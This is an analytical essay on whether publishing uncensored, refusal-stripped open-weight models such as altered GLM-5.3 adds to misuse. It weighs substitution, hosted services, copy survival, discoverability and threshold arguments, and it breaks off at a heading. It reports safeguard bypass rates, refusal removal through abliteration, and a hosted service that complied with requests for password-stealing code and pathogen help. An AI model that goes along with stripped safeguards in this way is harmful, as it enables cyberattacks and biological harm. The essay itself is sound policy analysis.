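GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, shows how wide the gap between models can be. Researchers at Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, tested whether it could turn software flaws into working attacks. In one set of tests on part of the Chrome browser, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has released only to selected organisations, succeeded in 56. In a harder test, which required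 taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 completed 4% of 100 tasks and its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other recent open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero.

Four tasks against none is a small difference, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this test alone would be weak evidence. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models for cyber capability in its own assessment. An uncensored Kimi K3 would be a poor replacement for an uncensored GLM-5.3 for someone attempting attacks of this difficulty, though it would work perfectly well for writing scam e-mails.

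The base model itself is also a substitute, though publishers rarely mention it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. This supports the defence, because a determined misuser who could not get an uncensored version might achieve much the same with the ordinary one. It also suggests that most of the new danger came from Z.ai's release rather than from the later uncensoring. Users of the uncensored version still avoid having to work around refusals, which probably matters most to casual misusers.

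Hardware can matter as much as capability. Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that a $400 laptop is now enough for this kind of work, but that can only be true of fairly small models. Tom's Hardware says that running an uncensored GLM-5.3 at a workable level would take enormous computing power. So someone with only a laptop can't replace a small model with a very large one, however many versions of the large one are online.

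A repackaged copy can add something if it lets more people run the model, although people who post such copies otherwise seem to have the best claim to the defence that their release adds nothing. If the original runs only on expensive machines, most people can't use it in place of a compressed copy, so the first person to post a version that fits on a home computer brings the model to people who could not have used it before. The defence is much stronger for the twentieth compressed copy of the same size.

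Altering a model may also reduce its quality. Anthropic's researchers made an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, and Kumari reports that it could still do most of its normal tasks. It refused 6% of harmful requests, while their uncensored version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. So even one team's versions of two closely related models are not quite interchangeable. A careful version can be noticeably better than a crude one of the same base model. A publisher who advertises how much of the original's ability he has preserved gives a reason to think his release is hard to replace.

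Language and modality (the kinds of input and output a model handles) are more obvious limits on substitution. A fraudster who writes in English has thousands of models to choose from, but one who needs convincing Icelandic may have very few. A text-only model can't replace one that reads images if the task is to extract details from photos of identity cards.

These differences matter even when the replacement rate is high, because a misuser may go ahead with a worse model and do less damage. Let r be the share of misusers who would have gone ahead with another model, even a worse one, and let q be the harm they would do with it as a fraction of the harm they do with this one. The added harm is then U × s × (1 − r × q), measured in incidents of the original severity. With r still at 95% and q at 80%, the release in the example adds the equivalent of 1.2 incidents a year instead of 0.25. The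 publisher's argument therefore requires that misusers would switch to another model and do just as much harm with it.

### The fortieth version and the first

The argument that a release adds nothing is most convincing for, say, the fortieth uncensored version of a two-year-old model. The other 39 share its base model and mostly run on the same hardware, and newer, stronger models are also available. Someone looking for a model to misuse would probably not notice if the fortieth version were missing.

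The replacement rate for the first uncensored version of a new, stronger model depends on the task. Misusers have plenty of alternatives for tasks that older models can already do. If only the new model can do a task, their only alternative is the original version with its refusals, which some of them can get around. The replacement rate is therefore lowest for these tasks.

In another invented example, total misuse is still 1,000 incidents a year. If the fortieth version accounts for 0.05% of them and has a replacement rate of 99.5%, it adds 0.0025 incidents a year, or one every 400 years. If the first version of a stronger model accounts for 5% and has a replacement rate of 60%, it adds 20 a year, which is 8,000 times as many. Yet both publishers could truthfully say that thousands of uncensored models already exist.

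The total number of uncensored models is therefore almost irrelevant. A publisher needs to know how many existing models would do what his does, for the people who would misuse it, on the machines they have. For a new base model, that number may be zero on the day of release, however many uncensored models are already on Hugging Face.

A model released without an equivalent doesn't stay that way for long. The Irish Times reports that open models have historically narrowed the gap with the leading closed ones within six to 12 months, so a model that is exceptional today may be ordinary next year. But a publisher decides at a particular time, and later equivalents don't undo the misuse that occurs before they appear.

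### When the first publisher is only hours ahead

The first publisher can answer that this period is very short, since Weidmann says he uncensored Gemma 4 in 90 minutes. If other people were about to do the same, his release made an uncensored Gemma 4 available only a few hours sooner.

For a popular base model this is a good argument. Suppose that 50 incidents a year would involve the new model and that the next equivalent version would appear six hours after the first. Even if none of the misusers would have settled for an older model, only about 0.03 incidents would fall within those six hours, and some of those would otherwise have happened a little later. In the long run the same models are available either way. If the forecast is right, the first publisher of a popular model is in nearly the same position as the fortieth. This strengthens the defence substantially.

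The 90-minute figure doesn't establish the forecast. It is Weidmann's own claim, and it measures the time between the developer's release and his version. The argument depends on the time between his version and the next one of equal quality. If the next had taken three weeks, he would have made a model of that quality available three weeks earlier, however fast he worked. With Gemma 4 the gap was probably short, since many people could have done the same. But they could do it partly because Weidmann had given them his tool, so he helped create the competition that makes his versions seem inevitable.

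The forecast is weaker for other models. Few people may want to alter an obscure model, and few can easily handle a very large one. A publisher may be months ahead of anyone else, or may be the only person who would ever have released an uncensored version. In the example above, a six-month gap would contain 25 incidents, compared with 0.03 in a six-hour gap.

A few hours can also matter more than an average suggests. Software companies often race attackers, because a flaw is dangerous from the moment attackers can exploit it until it is fixed. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Developers rushed to repair their systems, and some organisations took their websites offline in the meantime. During such a week,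 a capable uncensored model released a day early could contribute to attacks that would have failed a day later. Most early releases will not coincide with an emergency, so the expected harm may still be small, but it is unevenly spread over the year.

Some developers consider it worthwhile to delay wide access to a model. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Both delays were much longer than six hours, so they don't show that six hours matter. But because defenders can use a delay, "it would have happened eventually" is not enough to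 show that a release makes no difference.

The first publisher can claim that his release makes no lasting difference to what is available, but he can claim it makes no difference at all only if nothing important happens before someone else publishes a similar model. He usually doesn't learn how long that would take until after he has published.

### Uncensored models as a service

People can use a very large model with only an internet connection if a hosted service runs it on its own computers. Without such a service, very large models seem to pose less of a problem, because hardly anyone can run them at home.

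At the end of August 2026 the Californian start-up Abliteration launched such a service based on GLM-5.3. Customers can use it in a web browser or connect their own software to it, SC Media reports. The company still counts as a publisher even though, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), it sells access and does not offer the altered weights for download.

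If the service did not exist, a customer with a rack of specialised processors could run an altered GLM-5.3 himself. A customer with only a laptop would have to use a smaller uncensored model, try to get around the refusals of the ordinary GLM-5.3, or find a different host. The files on Hugging Face are of little use to the customer with a laptop, so citing them does not help the company's case. The service should be compared with others that offer a similarly capable model without refusals, and there are presumably far fewer of those.

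The company's marketing also implies that its model offers something others don't. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company says that its model does security work "other models refuse to do". Its website claims that the base model's reasoning and coding strength "carry over unchanged". The company would have difficulty telling customers this while telling critics that the service duplicates what everyone already has. Both claims could be true if the company is comparing its service with mainstream chatbots when it addresses customers and with other uncensored models when it answers critics, but it would then have to identify those uncensored models and show that its customers could run them.

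In October the company added a cheaper model, which Wright reports is based on a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and accepts images as well as text. The lower price brings in people who couldn't afford the first model. But the new model may not replace the GLM-5.3 service for difficult attacks, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's harder test. The company appears to use a later build than the one Anthropic tested, so the gap may have narrowed. The company's two uncensored models may therefore be substitutes for some purposes but not for others.

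A hosted service gives a misuser less privacy than a downloaded model, because he has to send his requests to somebody else's computers and pay for them. A cautious criminal may therefore prefer a weaker model on his own machine. The company reduces this disadvantage by promising on its sales page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, not to retain customers' prompts or the model's responses. It also has not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media.

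The company also keeps control that someone who posts weights gives up. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company could add to that list, turn away a customer or withdraw the model tomorrow. It can therefore never say that the matter is beyond its control, and the question of whether its service adds misuse arises again each day the service stays open. Its limits leave out a good deal. According to Wright, TechCrunch found that the service complied with requests for code to steal saved passwords and for help in cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

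The company can't yet defend itself by saying that its users could go elsewhere, but competition may eventually make that true. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted to his followers that a "grey market" would grow around such models. If ten companies offered an uncensored GLM-5.3 at the same price and with the same lack of checks, closing one would hardly make misuse more difficult. The replacement rate would then be high for hosted access too, but only because the other nine had made the same choice.

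### The same reasoning applied to the benefits

Schwartz told NPR that anyone can now run a leading model of their own and put it to very good or very bad use. Publishers emphasise the benefits, such as fiction that mainstream chatbots won't write, security research and access for people whom companies would exclude. But a release that only duplicates existing models adds no more to these benefits than to misuse, and one that is better or easier to use also helps people who misuse it.

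Under the formula, redundancy shrinks benefits and harms by the same factor when their replacement rates are equal. Suppose that 10,000 useful sessions and five incidents of misuse run on a release in a year, and that the replacement rate is 95% for both. The release adds 500 useful sessions and 0.25 incidents. There are 2,000 useful sessions for each incident whether we count everything that runs on the release or only what it adds. Redundancy therefore can't turn a bad kind of release into a good one. If the benefits of an uncensored model outweigh its harms, they did so for the first one too, and the publisher should defend the release on that ground. If they don't, the latest copy is also bad on balance, although redundancy reduces the net harm it adds.

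The publisher's best reply is that the replacement rates differ. Perhaps 99% of misusers would switch to another model but only 80% of legitimate users would, because criminals are highly motivated and a novelist who wants help with a violent scene won't spend a weekend comparing models. At those rates, the release adds 2,000 useful sessions and 0.05 incidents, a far better ratio than the original. This could well be true of some releases. But the argument holds only if the legitimate users are casual and the misusers are determined, since casual misusers are as easily discouraged as the novelist.

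The reply works least well for security research, which is probably the most impressive of the benefits. Professional security teams are determined, skilled and often well funded, so they should have little trouble finding a substitute. SC Media reports that some security firms find uncensored models valuable for simulating attacks, while others prefer to adapt existing models themselves. Some defenders also have access to tools that attackers can't get, such as Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's restricted programme. The replacement rate may therefore be higher for these defenders than for attackers, which is the opposite of what the publisher's argument needs. Independent researchers and small firms are in a weaker position. Gizmodo notes that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 model refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. An uncensored model may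 give such people something they lacked, but it may do the same for unskilled attackers, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit it.

Another reply is that most uses are lawful. This is very plausible, although nobody has measured it. It matters when weighing benefits against harms, but it does not affect whether misusers would switch. A release with 10,000 lawful users and five misusers adds as much misuse as one with ten lawful users and the same five misusers, if r is the same. The benefits and harms also fall on different people, as when a novelist saves some time and a stranger loses her savings. A publisher may still argue that many small benefits justify a slight increase in risk to others, as we accept with cars and kitchen knives. But he then concedes that the release increases risk, so he is no longer using the negligible-difference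 defence.

A more interesting reply is that publishing models improves technique, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone using the model. Other people can examine a posted model, measure what the alteration damaged and do better next time, and developers can learn how to make refusals harder to remove. If the new model was made in a new way, an older uncensored model can't replace it for this purpose. Better techniques also give misusers better uncensored models, but the knowledge is still a contribution that counting the existing models would miss.

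Even so, researchers can sometimes share a technique without sharing every model made with it. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, published his results, his code and most of the altered models he tested, but withheld five variants of Gemma-2-27B. Most publishers could not use this reply anyway, because running an automated tool on a familiar model, or compressing someone else's, teaches other researchers very little.

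## What an extra copy does to availability and discoverability

A critic can accept that everyone who misuses a model would otherwise have found a perfect substitute, and still object to its release. Substitutes can be withdrawn, and they are useful only to people who find them. Each new copy may therefore do harm by making uncensored models harder to withdraw and easier to find. On this view, the large supply that the defence takes as given is itself the harm, and each release adds to it. Whether a new copy matters depends on how many copies already exist, where they are and who sees them.

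### How likely a model is to survive

Suppose n copies of a model are online and, over the next year, hosts remove each copy with probability d, independently of the rest. They remove all n with probability dⁿ, so at least one copy survives with probability 1 − dⁿ. An extra copy changes whether the model stays available only if hosts remove the first n but not the new one, so it adds dⁿ(1 − d) to the chance of survival.

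If d is 0.9, the model has a 41.0% chance of still being available after a year with five copies and a 46.9% chance with six, so the sixth adds 5.9 percentage points. With 100 copies the chance is already 99.997%, and the 101st adds about 0.0003 points. The table shows the gain from one more copy, in percentage points, for three removal rates.

| Copies already online | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
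| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.0003 | 0.37 |

A late copy matters more when hosts remove models more aggressively, because the existing copies are less likely to survive. But if removals are independent, the 101st copy adds at most 0.37 percentage points to the chance that at least one survives, a maximum reached when each copy has about a 99% chance of being removed (d ≈ 0.99). The objection to posting another copy is therefore weak against someone who adds to 100 existing copies, however aggressively hosts remove them. It is much stronger against the first person to repost a model that exists in only one place.

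Many models are nearer to the top of the table than the total supply suggests. 10a Labs found that other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, so the average model has three or four copies in all. At d = 0.9, one more would add about 7 points. The number of copies also varies widely. A single producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 of the 8,164 repackaged copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals average fewer than two. One model commissioned by a commercial AI service has 73 copies. A good many originals may have no repackaged copies, but the average doesn't show how many.

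A publisher can object that this count is too narrow. If somebody else has uncensored the same base model equally well, that version is also a backup, even though it isn't a copy of the same file. Counted this way, n may be in the dozens for a popular base model but only 1 for an obscure one, in which case reposting the uncensored version makes it considerably more likely to last. Whether that is bad depends on what the model can do. Hardly anyone is worse off because an outdated model that nobody uses is still online in three years, unless making its survival more certain matters in itself.

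### One host, one policy

However, removals of copies are correlated, because most of the copies in these surveys are on Hugging Face, which has one owner and one content policy. If the company banned uncensored models, it could take down every copy on the platform in the same week.

Suppose that 100 copies of a model are on one platform, and that there is a 30% chance that the platform will ban the model this year and remove them all. The model then has at most a 70% chance of staying available, and a 101st copy on the same platform adds almost nothing. A single copy on a second platform, with a 50% chance of staying up whatever the first platform does, raises the model's chance from 70% to 85%. These numbers are invented, but in general, when one decision can remove many copies together, a new copy adds more if that decision wouldn't remove it too.

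Copies of different models can also disappear together if they are on the same account. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, and the largest made 36%. The second-largest had posted 936 copies, or 11% of the total, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data.

10a Labs treats this case as evidence of persistence and asserts that the 936 copies survive as downstream copies elsewhere, but it gives no count of them and describes no later check. The claim is plausible to the extent that the originals and other repackagers' copies were on other accounts. But the episode shows that removals can come in large batches, which the simple formula leaves out. Reposting a model on a fourth major account protects it against this kind of loss, while a big repackager adds little protection by posting a second compressed version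 on the same account as the first.

Putting copies on different registries (catalogues from which software can fetch a model) protects against removal better than putting them under different accounts, because no single company controls all the registries. Offering the model in different formats probably protects it less. A converted copy may escape a search for one particular file, but it is still subject to the same platform's rules.

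Private copies weaken the objection. Anybody who has downloaded a model can post it again, so a model that disappears from every public site may reappear a month later, and its availability depends only partly on public copies. Hosts also seem to remove few uncensored models at present. If each copy has a 10% chance of being removed (d = 0.1), at least one of two copies survives with 99% probability, and a third copy adds 0.9 points. In these conditions, another copy would mainly help if hosts adopted a stricter policy, which they may never do.

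An extra copy is most valuable as a backup where uncensored models are scarce. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj checked a major service that gives customers access to models running on other companies' computers. In October 2025, he found that one of its 529 models was uncensored. A second would have doubled the supply there, although Hugging Face already had thousands. A publisher who says that thousands exist may therefore still be adding a model to a service that has only one.

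### Finding a model by chance

The second half of the objection concerns people who are not looking very hard. Suppose a casual user opens 20 listings at random on a site with 1,000 unmodified models and m uncensored ones. If each pick is independent, the chance that at least one is uncensored is 1 − (1000/(1000 + m))²⁰. That chance is 18.0% with ten uncensored models and 19.7% with 11.

| Uncensored models already listed | Chance of finding one | Gain from one more, in points |
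| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18.0% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 85.1% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | about 0.000001 |

One more release makes a noticeable difference on a small site. Once half the listings are uncensored, a user is practically certain to find an uncensored model anyway, so another release adds almost nothing.

Hugging Face differs from the last row because uncensored models are a tiny share of what it hosts. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. If about 6,500 of them were uncensored, as Stokel-Walker reported for July, a person opening 20 random listings would have about a 4% chance of finding one. One more release would raise that chance by about 0.0006 percentage points. The gain is negligible here too, but for the opposite reason, because the new model would be one of more than three million.

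Someone who has heard the word "uncensored" can type it into a model-hosting site's search box and get a full page of results whether there are 100 such models or 10,000. The first uncensored model ever posted gives this user something to find. After that, another release hardly changes the user's chances of finding one, and a poor release might make a good model slightly harder to pick out.

The discoverability objection is therefore weak as a claim about numbers. It would apply to a small or new platform, or to a search that returns few results, such as one for a model that handles a rare language. Otherwise, a late publisher can fairly say that his release makes uncensored models no easier to find, if people find them the way the formula assumes.

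### Ranking, defaults and reputation

Platforms rank their listings, so uncensored models can make up a larger share of what visitors see than of the platform as a whole. On 28 October, Hugging Face's model page showed 30 models, sorted by what was "trending". Four had names that advertised them as uncensored or something similar. Three of these were language models and one made images. Such models therefore made up about 13% of the first page, compared with roughly 0.2% of the platform. A visitor would have come across them without searching for an uncensored model.

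This is one page on one day, and another day's list might contain more or fewer. But it shows that a listing's position can matter far more than the number of listings. That visitor could see all four on the first page, but would not have seen a thousand further uploads that never reached it.

A release's effect also depends on what would otherwise have filled its place. If one of the four had not existed, the model in 31st position would have moved up, and at the rate on that page it would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of being uncensored. The publisher's release therefore probably did increase the number of uncensored models that casual visitors saw. In a search for "uncensored", however, the next result is nearly always another uncensored model, so removing the top one changes little for people who search.

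Reputation also shortens the search for a beginner, who can't judge a model by looking at its files and so goes by the publisher's name, the download count or a recommendation. It may not change the result very much, though. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 uncensored models on 50 unsafe prompts and found that they complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for five ordinary models. The standard deviation among the uncensored models was 11.4 percentage points, and only about 3% of their replies were errors or nonsense. A person who chose one of these models at random would usually have got one that worked. The selection favoured larger and more recent models, so a random pick from the whole platform might do worse.

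Well-known accounts also respond to demand. The largest repackager takes public requests for conversions, and 10a Labs counted about 3,000 discussions there. A user whose computer can't run a model can ask for a version that will work, and somebody may make it. Such an account supplies versions that people have looked for and failed to find, so it increases availability more than one would expect from the number of files it hosts.

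A copy can also be easier to get than the original. Some publishers make people log in or accept conditions before they download a model. Sokhansanj points out that third parties who repost models don't necessarily ask for the credentials that the original hosts require, which lets users avoid having their downloads tracked. Even an identical copy may therefore reach people whom the login page would have put off. For casual users, removing the login could matter more than adding another hundred copies behind it.

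### Applications built on uncensored models

Most people never download a model's weights. They use an application that someone else has connected to a model, so application developers' choices also affect availability. 10a Labs studied these choices by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for model names, application keywords and topic tags, partly in Chinese and Japanese. It found 44,705 candidate projects and classified 1,643 of them as using an uncensored model, recommending one or having one as their default.

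The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool set off the boom in uncensored models. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of a registry that lets developers add a model with a single command. The instructions of 43% of the applications mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

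One family of uncensored models is used in 499 applications, or 30% of the total. The researchers attribute this mainly to the family being in the registry by default, and less to how much its creator has published. If they are right, that listing increased the use of uncensored models more than thousands of ordinary uploads did.

However, the evidence for this explanation is mostly timing. The study has no comparison group of applications built on ordinary models. If those multiplied at the same rate in 2025, the cause might be better coding assistants or growing interest in running any kind of model at home. The registry may also appear in so many instructions because it is a common way to run models. The figures do show that applications were already multiplying before the boom in supply, which is enough to undermine the idea that each extra model leads to a proportional number of applications,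 but they are weaker evidence of what caused the growth.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud or making malware, or for content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% "ambiguous" because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The results include no category for harmless applications, though 16% of the projects process documents. The malicious category is also broad, since content that exploits the lack of safeguards could include erotic fiction. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators, while 257 were cybersecurity tools, which both attackers and defenders use.

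As with the model counts, nobody compared the AI classifier's sorting with human judgement. The risk of error is greater here because so few candidates qualified. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 43,000 unsuitable projects, it would add about 430 false entries, more than a quarter of the final total. It may also have missed real applications, and GitHub's search limits cut off some results in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

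An application may also exist without anybody using it. The 1,643 projects had just over 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. A star is roughly a bookmark, so most of these projects had attracted very little attention. That attention was also uneven. The producer of the 192 much-copied originals is behind only 109 of the applications, but those had 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total.

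### Most releases hardly matter and a few matter a great deal

Downloads are concentrated in the same way. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded about 43.1 million downloads up to September 2025, from 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts. The top five accounts had 60.6% of these downloads, the top ten had 76.8% and the top 20 had 85.8%, which left about 14% for the other 1,283 accounts.

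The journal *Future Internet* published a two-page annotation to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* in January 2026. Drexel University's catalogue entry does not specify what the annotation changes, and the figures here are from the October 2025 version. The paper's detailed results show that five accounts received 60.6% of downloads, but its abstract mistakenly attributes over 60% to the "top 5% of providers". Five per cent of the 1,303 accounts would be about 65 accounts, and their share must be at least the 85.8% held by the top 20.

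Download totals by account exaggerate the differences between individual releases, because the top accounts also post far more models. The top 20 accounts host 4,647 of the repositories, which average about 8,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for everyone else's. That is a ratio of roughly five to one, whereas the average top-five account had more than a thousand times as many downloads as the average account outside the top 20. These figures are rough, because Hugging Face gave no download numbers for 837 repositories.

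It is fair to judge a prolific publisher's releases by their combined effect. Someone who releases models steadily, answers requests and builds a following has adopted a policy, and is presumably not making an unrelated decision each time. The producer of 192 originals could have said of each one that it made a negligible difference, and this might have been nearly true each time. Together, though, his releases have led to about 1,800 repackaged copies.

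The most popular releases also get far more downloads than the average. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for more than 6,000 models whose own publishers had labelled them as lacking safeguards, or about 3,700 each. On Hugging Face's trending page in October, the three uncensored language models showed 1.73 million, 27,100 and 9,150 downloads. The periods may not match, but the first model is clearly far above the average, and it had nearly 190 times as many downloads as the third.

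These findings support the defence for most publishers. Someone who posts one model from an unknown account will probably reach few people and not change what is available or easy to find. But the findings undermine the defence for the most visible publishers, because hardly anyone uses the "thousands of others" it cites. A publisher with a large following can also tell from his earlier download figures that a new release is likely to be widely used.

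Even for the most popular releases, the number of downloads is only an upper limit on what the release adds. If the largest account had never existed, many of its users would have downloaded another account's version, and another account would have become the largest.

### Whether removing one model is pointless

If adding one model makes no difference, it seems to follow that removing one makes no difference either. Platforms and their defenders can use the second claim to excuse not removing models, just as publishers use the first to excuse releasing them.

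A recent removal on Hugging Face seems to support this argument. In early October 2026, the company took down an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use, Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November. The same account still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. Other accounts also offered models marketed for attacks, including one whose creators claimed to have tested its ability to produce ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types). Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one such model and left the others.

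Someone who wanted the removed model could therefore have found a near-equivalent on the same account within minutes. The removal may have put off a few people who would not accept conditions, and it may have led publishers to choose blander names, which would make their models slightly harder to find but no less capable. There is no evidence of a larger effect. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a similar pattern with models for making fake sexual images of real people. After the journalists sent Hugging Face a list of these models, it removed some, left others up and did not ban the prolific uploaders.

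Removing many models might still have an effect. The best evidence comes from online piracy. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the dominant piracy site, in 2012, then 19 other sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Brett Danaher and three co-authors studied all three rounds in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), using the browsing records of a panel of British internet users. They compared people who had used the blocked sites before the order with people who had used them less or not at all, to separate the effect of a block from trends that affected everybody, such as the growth of Netflix.

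Blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase the use of legal services. Its users visited other piracy sites more, along with services that helped them get round the block. After blocks of 19 and 53 sites, users of those sites pirated less and used legal subscription sites more. In the 2014 round, their legal use rose by 7% to 12%.

An observer in 2012 could have seen that blocking one site was useless and wrongly concluded that all blocking was. Blocking one site leaves the alternatives as easy to reach as before, while blocking many makes users search again and perhaps fail several times. Many casual pirates seem to have decided that a subscription was less trouble. The study doesn't show how many sites had to be blocked, because no round blocked more than one site but fewer than 19. The rounds also took place in different years and covered different sites, so the number of sites may not fully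 explain the difference in results.

If uncensored models work the same way, removing one version of GLM-5.3 is like blocking The Pirate Bay alone, while removing most versions from the major platforms could discourage casual misusers, though not determined ones. The comparison is imperfect because a pirate has to return for each new film, whereas somebody who has downloaded a model can use it for years. A broad removal would therefore mostly affect people who don't have a model yet. Pirates also had a cheap legal way to watch much the same thing. An ordinary chatbot would serve a novelist well, but it will often refuse a fraudster, who therefore has more reason to keep looking than the pirate did, unless he loses interest altogether.

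Because repackaging is concentrated in a few large accounts, a broad removal might need fewer decisions than the number of models suggests. 10a Labs observes that changes at a few of these accounts would affect more of the supply than similar action against the scattered producers. One of the three largest accounts posts uncensored models almost incidentally, as 6% of more than 26,000 conversions, so it might stop if asked. Other accounts would probably take over some of the repackaging, particularly where users can request it. A platform could also leave the files up and keep them off its trending page, which would affect people who browse but not people who search.

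Another reason the mirror claim does not help publishers is that removing a model does not fully reverse its publication. The copies, blends and applications that other people have made from it remain. Suppose an original leads to two repackaged copies that nobody would otherwise have made. Not publishing it would have kept three files off the internet, while deleting it afterwards removes only one. Removal can therefore be nearly useless even when withholding the model would have made a real difference, and a publisher who expects his model to spread until he can no longer recall it has a reason to be more careful before he posts it.

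## Thresholds and the expected harm of one more release

A release that will almost certainly change nothing may still have a small chance of changing a great deal. In a long series of acts that each seem harmless, one may trigger a large effect, and the people involved usually can't tell beforehand which one. A publisher who is nearly certain that his model adds no misuse therefore has to ask how much it would add if he were wrong. Philosophers have developed this argument mainly through examples about buying chicken.

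### Twenty-five chickens

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher whose chickens arrive in crates of 25. He orders another crate only when he has sold 25 birds, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more. A customer who buys one chicken has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 birds suffer, so the expected effect of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or the suffering of one chicken. The size of the crate doesn't change this result, because a bigger crate lowers the chance and raises the harm in the same proportion.

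Barry and Øverland point out that Peter Singer had published the same argument, with the same example, in 1980. Singer supposed that one new vegetarian in 10,000 might be the one who saves 100,000 birds, and he considered a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing that as good as the certainty of saving ten.

Kagan adds a correction that matters for publishers, which is that a customer makes a difference only if the final total is an exact multiple of 25, whatever his place in the queue. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken today, so the butcher orders two crates. None of them makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because the butcher would also order two crates if only 66 people bought one. If exactly 50 people had bought chickens, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by staying away. Someone who has no idea what the total will be still has a 1-in-25 chance of making a difference,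 so the expected effect is still one chicken.

If n people together do harm of size B and good of size g, Kagan puts the expected result of each act at (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the group does more harm than good. If the formula applied to uncensored models, the negligible-difference defence would fail for every publisher once such models did more harm than good overall.

### Slack in the supply chain

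The formula assumes that each person's expected harm equals the average harm. Julia Nefsky, in her reply to Kagan, doubted that this holds for buying chickens. A factory farm probably produces as many birds as its space and money allow, and if one butcher orders fewer, the distributor may look for another customer. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, writes that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have so small a chance that for practical purposes they won't make one.

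Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, gives an example in which the average is plainly the wrong figure. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in his stove. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts, but a customer who knows all this knows that sales are very unlikely to reach it.

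Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that other customers buy exactly 18,000 shirts is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is about 0.00000006 of a shirt. Extreme months are more common in real sales than in a bell curve, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below one shirt.

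Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food, and ranchers underfeed their cattle in a bad year without reducing the herd. He argues that the slack at each stage doesn't have to be large, as long as it is reliably there. He compares the result to an election in which one candidate has a solid lead, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is far below one divided by the number of voters.

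Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves thresholds but doesn't remove them. If it spaces them further apart, each purchase is less likely to reach one, but a purchase that does may have a proportionally larger effect. Even if ranchers keep the same number of cattle this year, lower profits may persuade some of them to leave the business later. Above all, Richard's customer knows where the threshold is and how many shirts other people buy, whereas Hedden says he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens people eat worldwide or where the thresholds are. He thinks not even industry experts could estimate the thresholds.

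*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) supports Hedden's side. It cites an estimate that if shoppers bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. The expected effects of the million purchases, taken one after another, have to add up to 760,000, so they can't all be below 0.76. Unless a shopper has reason to think her purchase has much less effect than the others, she should assume its effect is roughly the same.

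I find this convincing for chickens. The arithmetic also works for uncensored models, but the last step does not. Suppose these models cause 10,000 incidents of misuse a year. That is an average of 0.81 incidents for each of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found. But a publisher knows roughly how many models were released before his, and he has good reason to think that the first few hundred added most of the harm. A shopper has no similar reason to think that her chicken matters less than anyone else's.

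### When the threshold has already been passed

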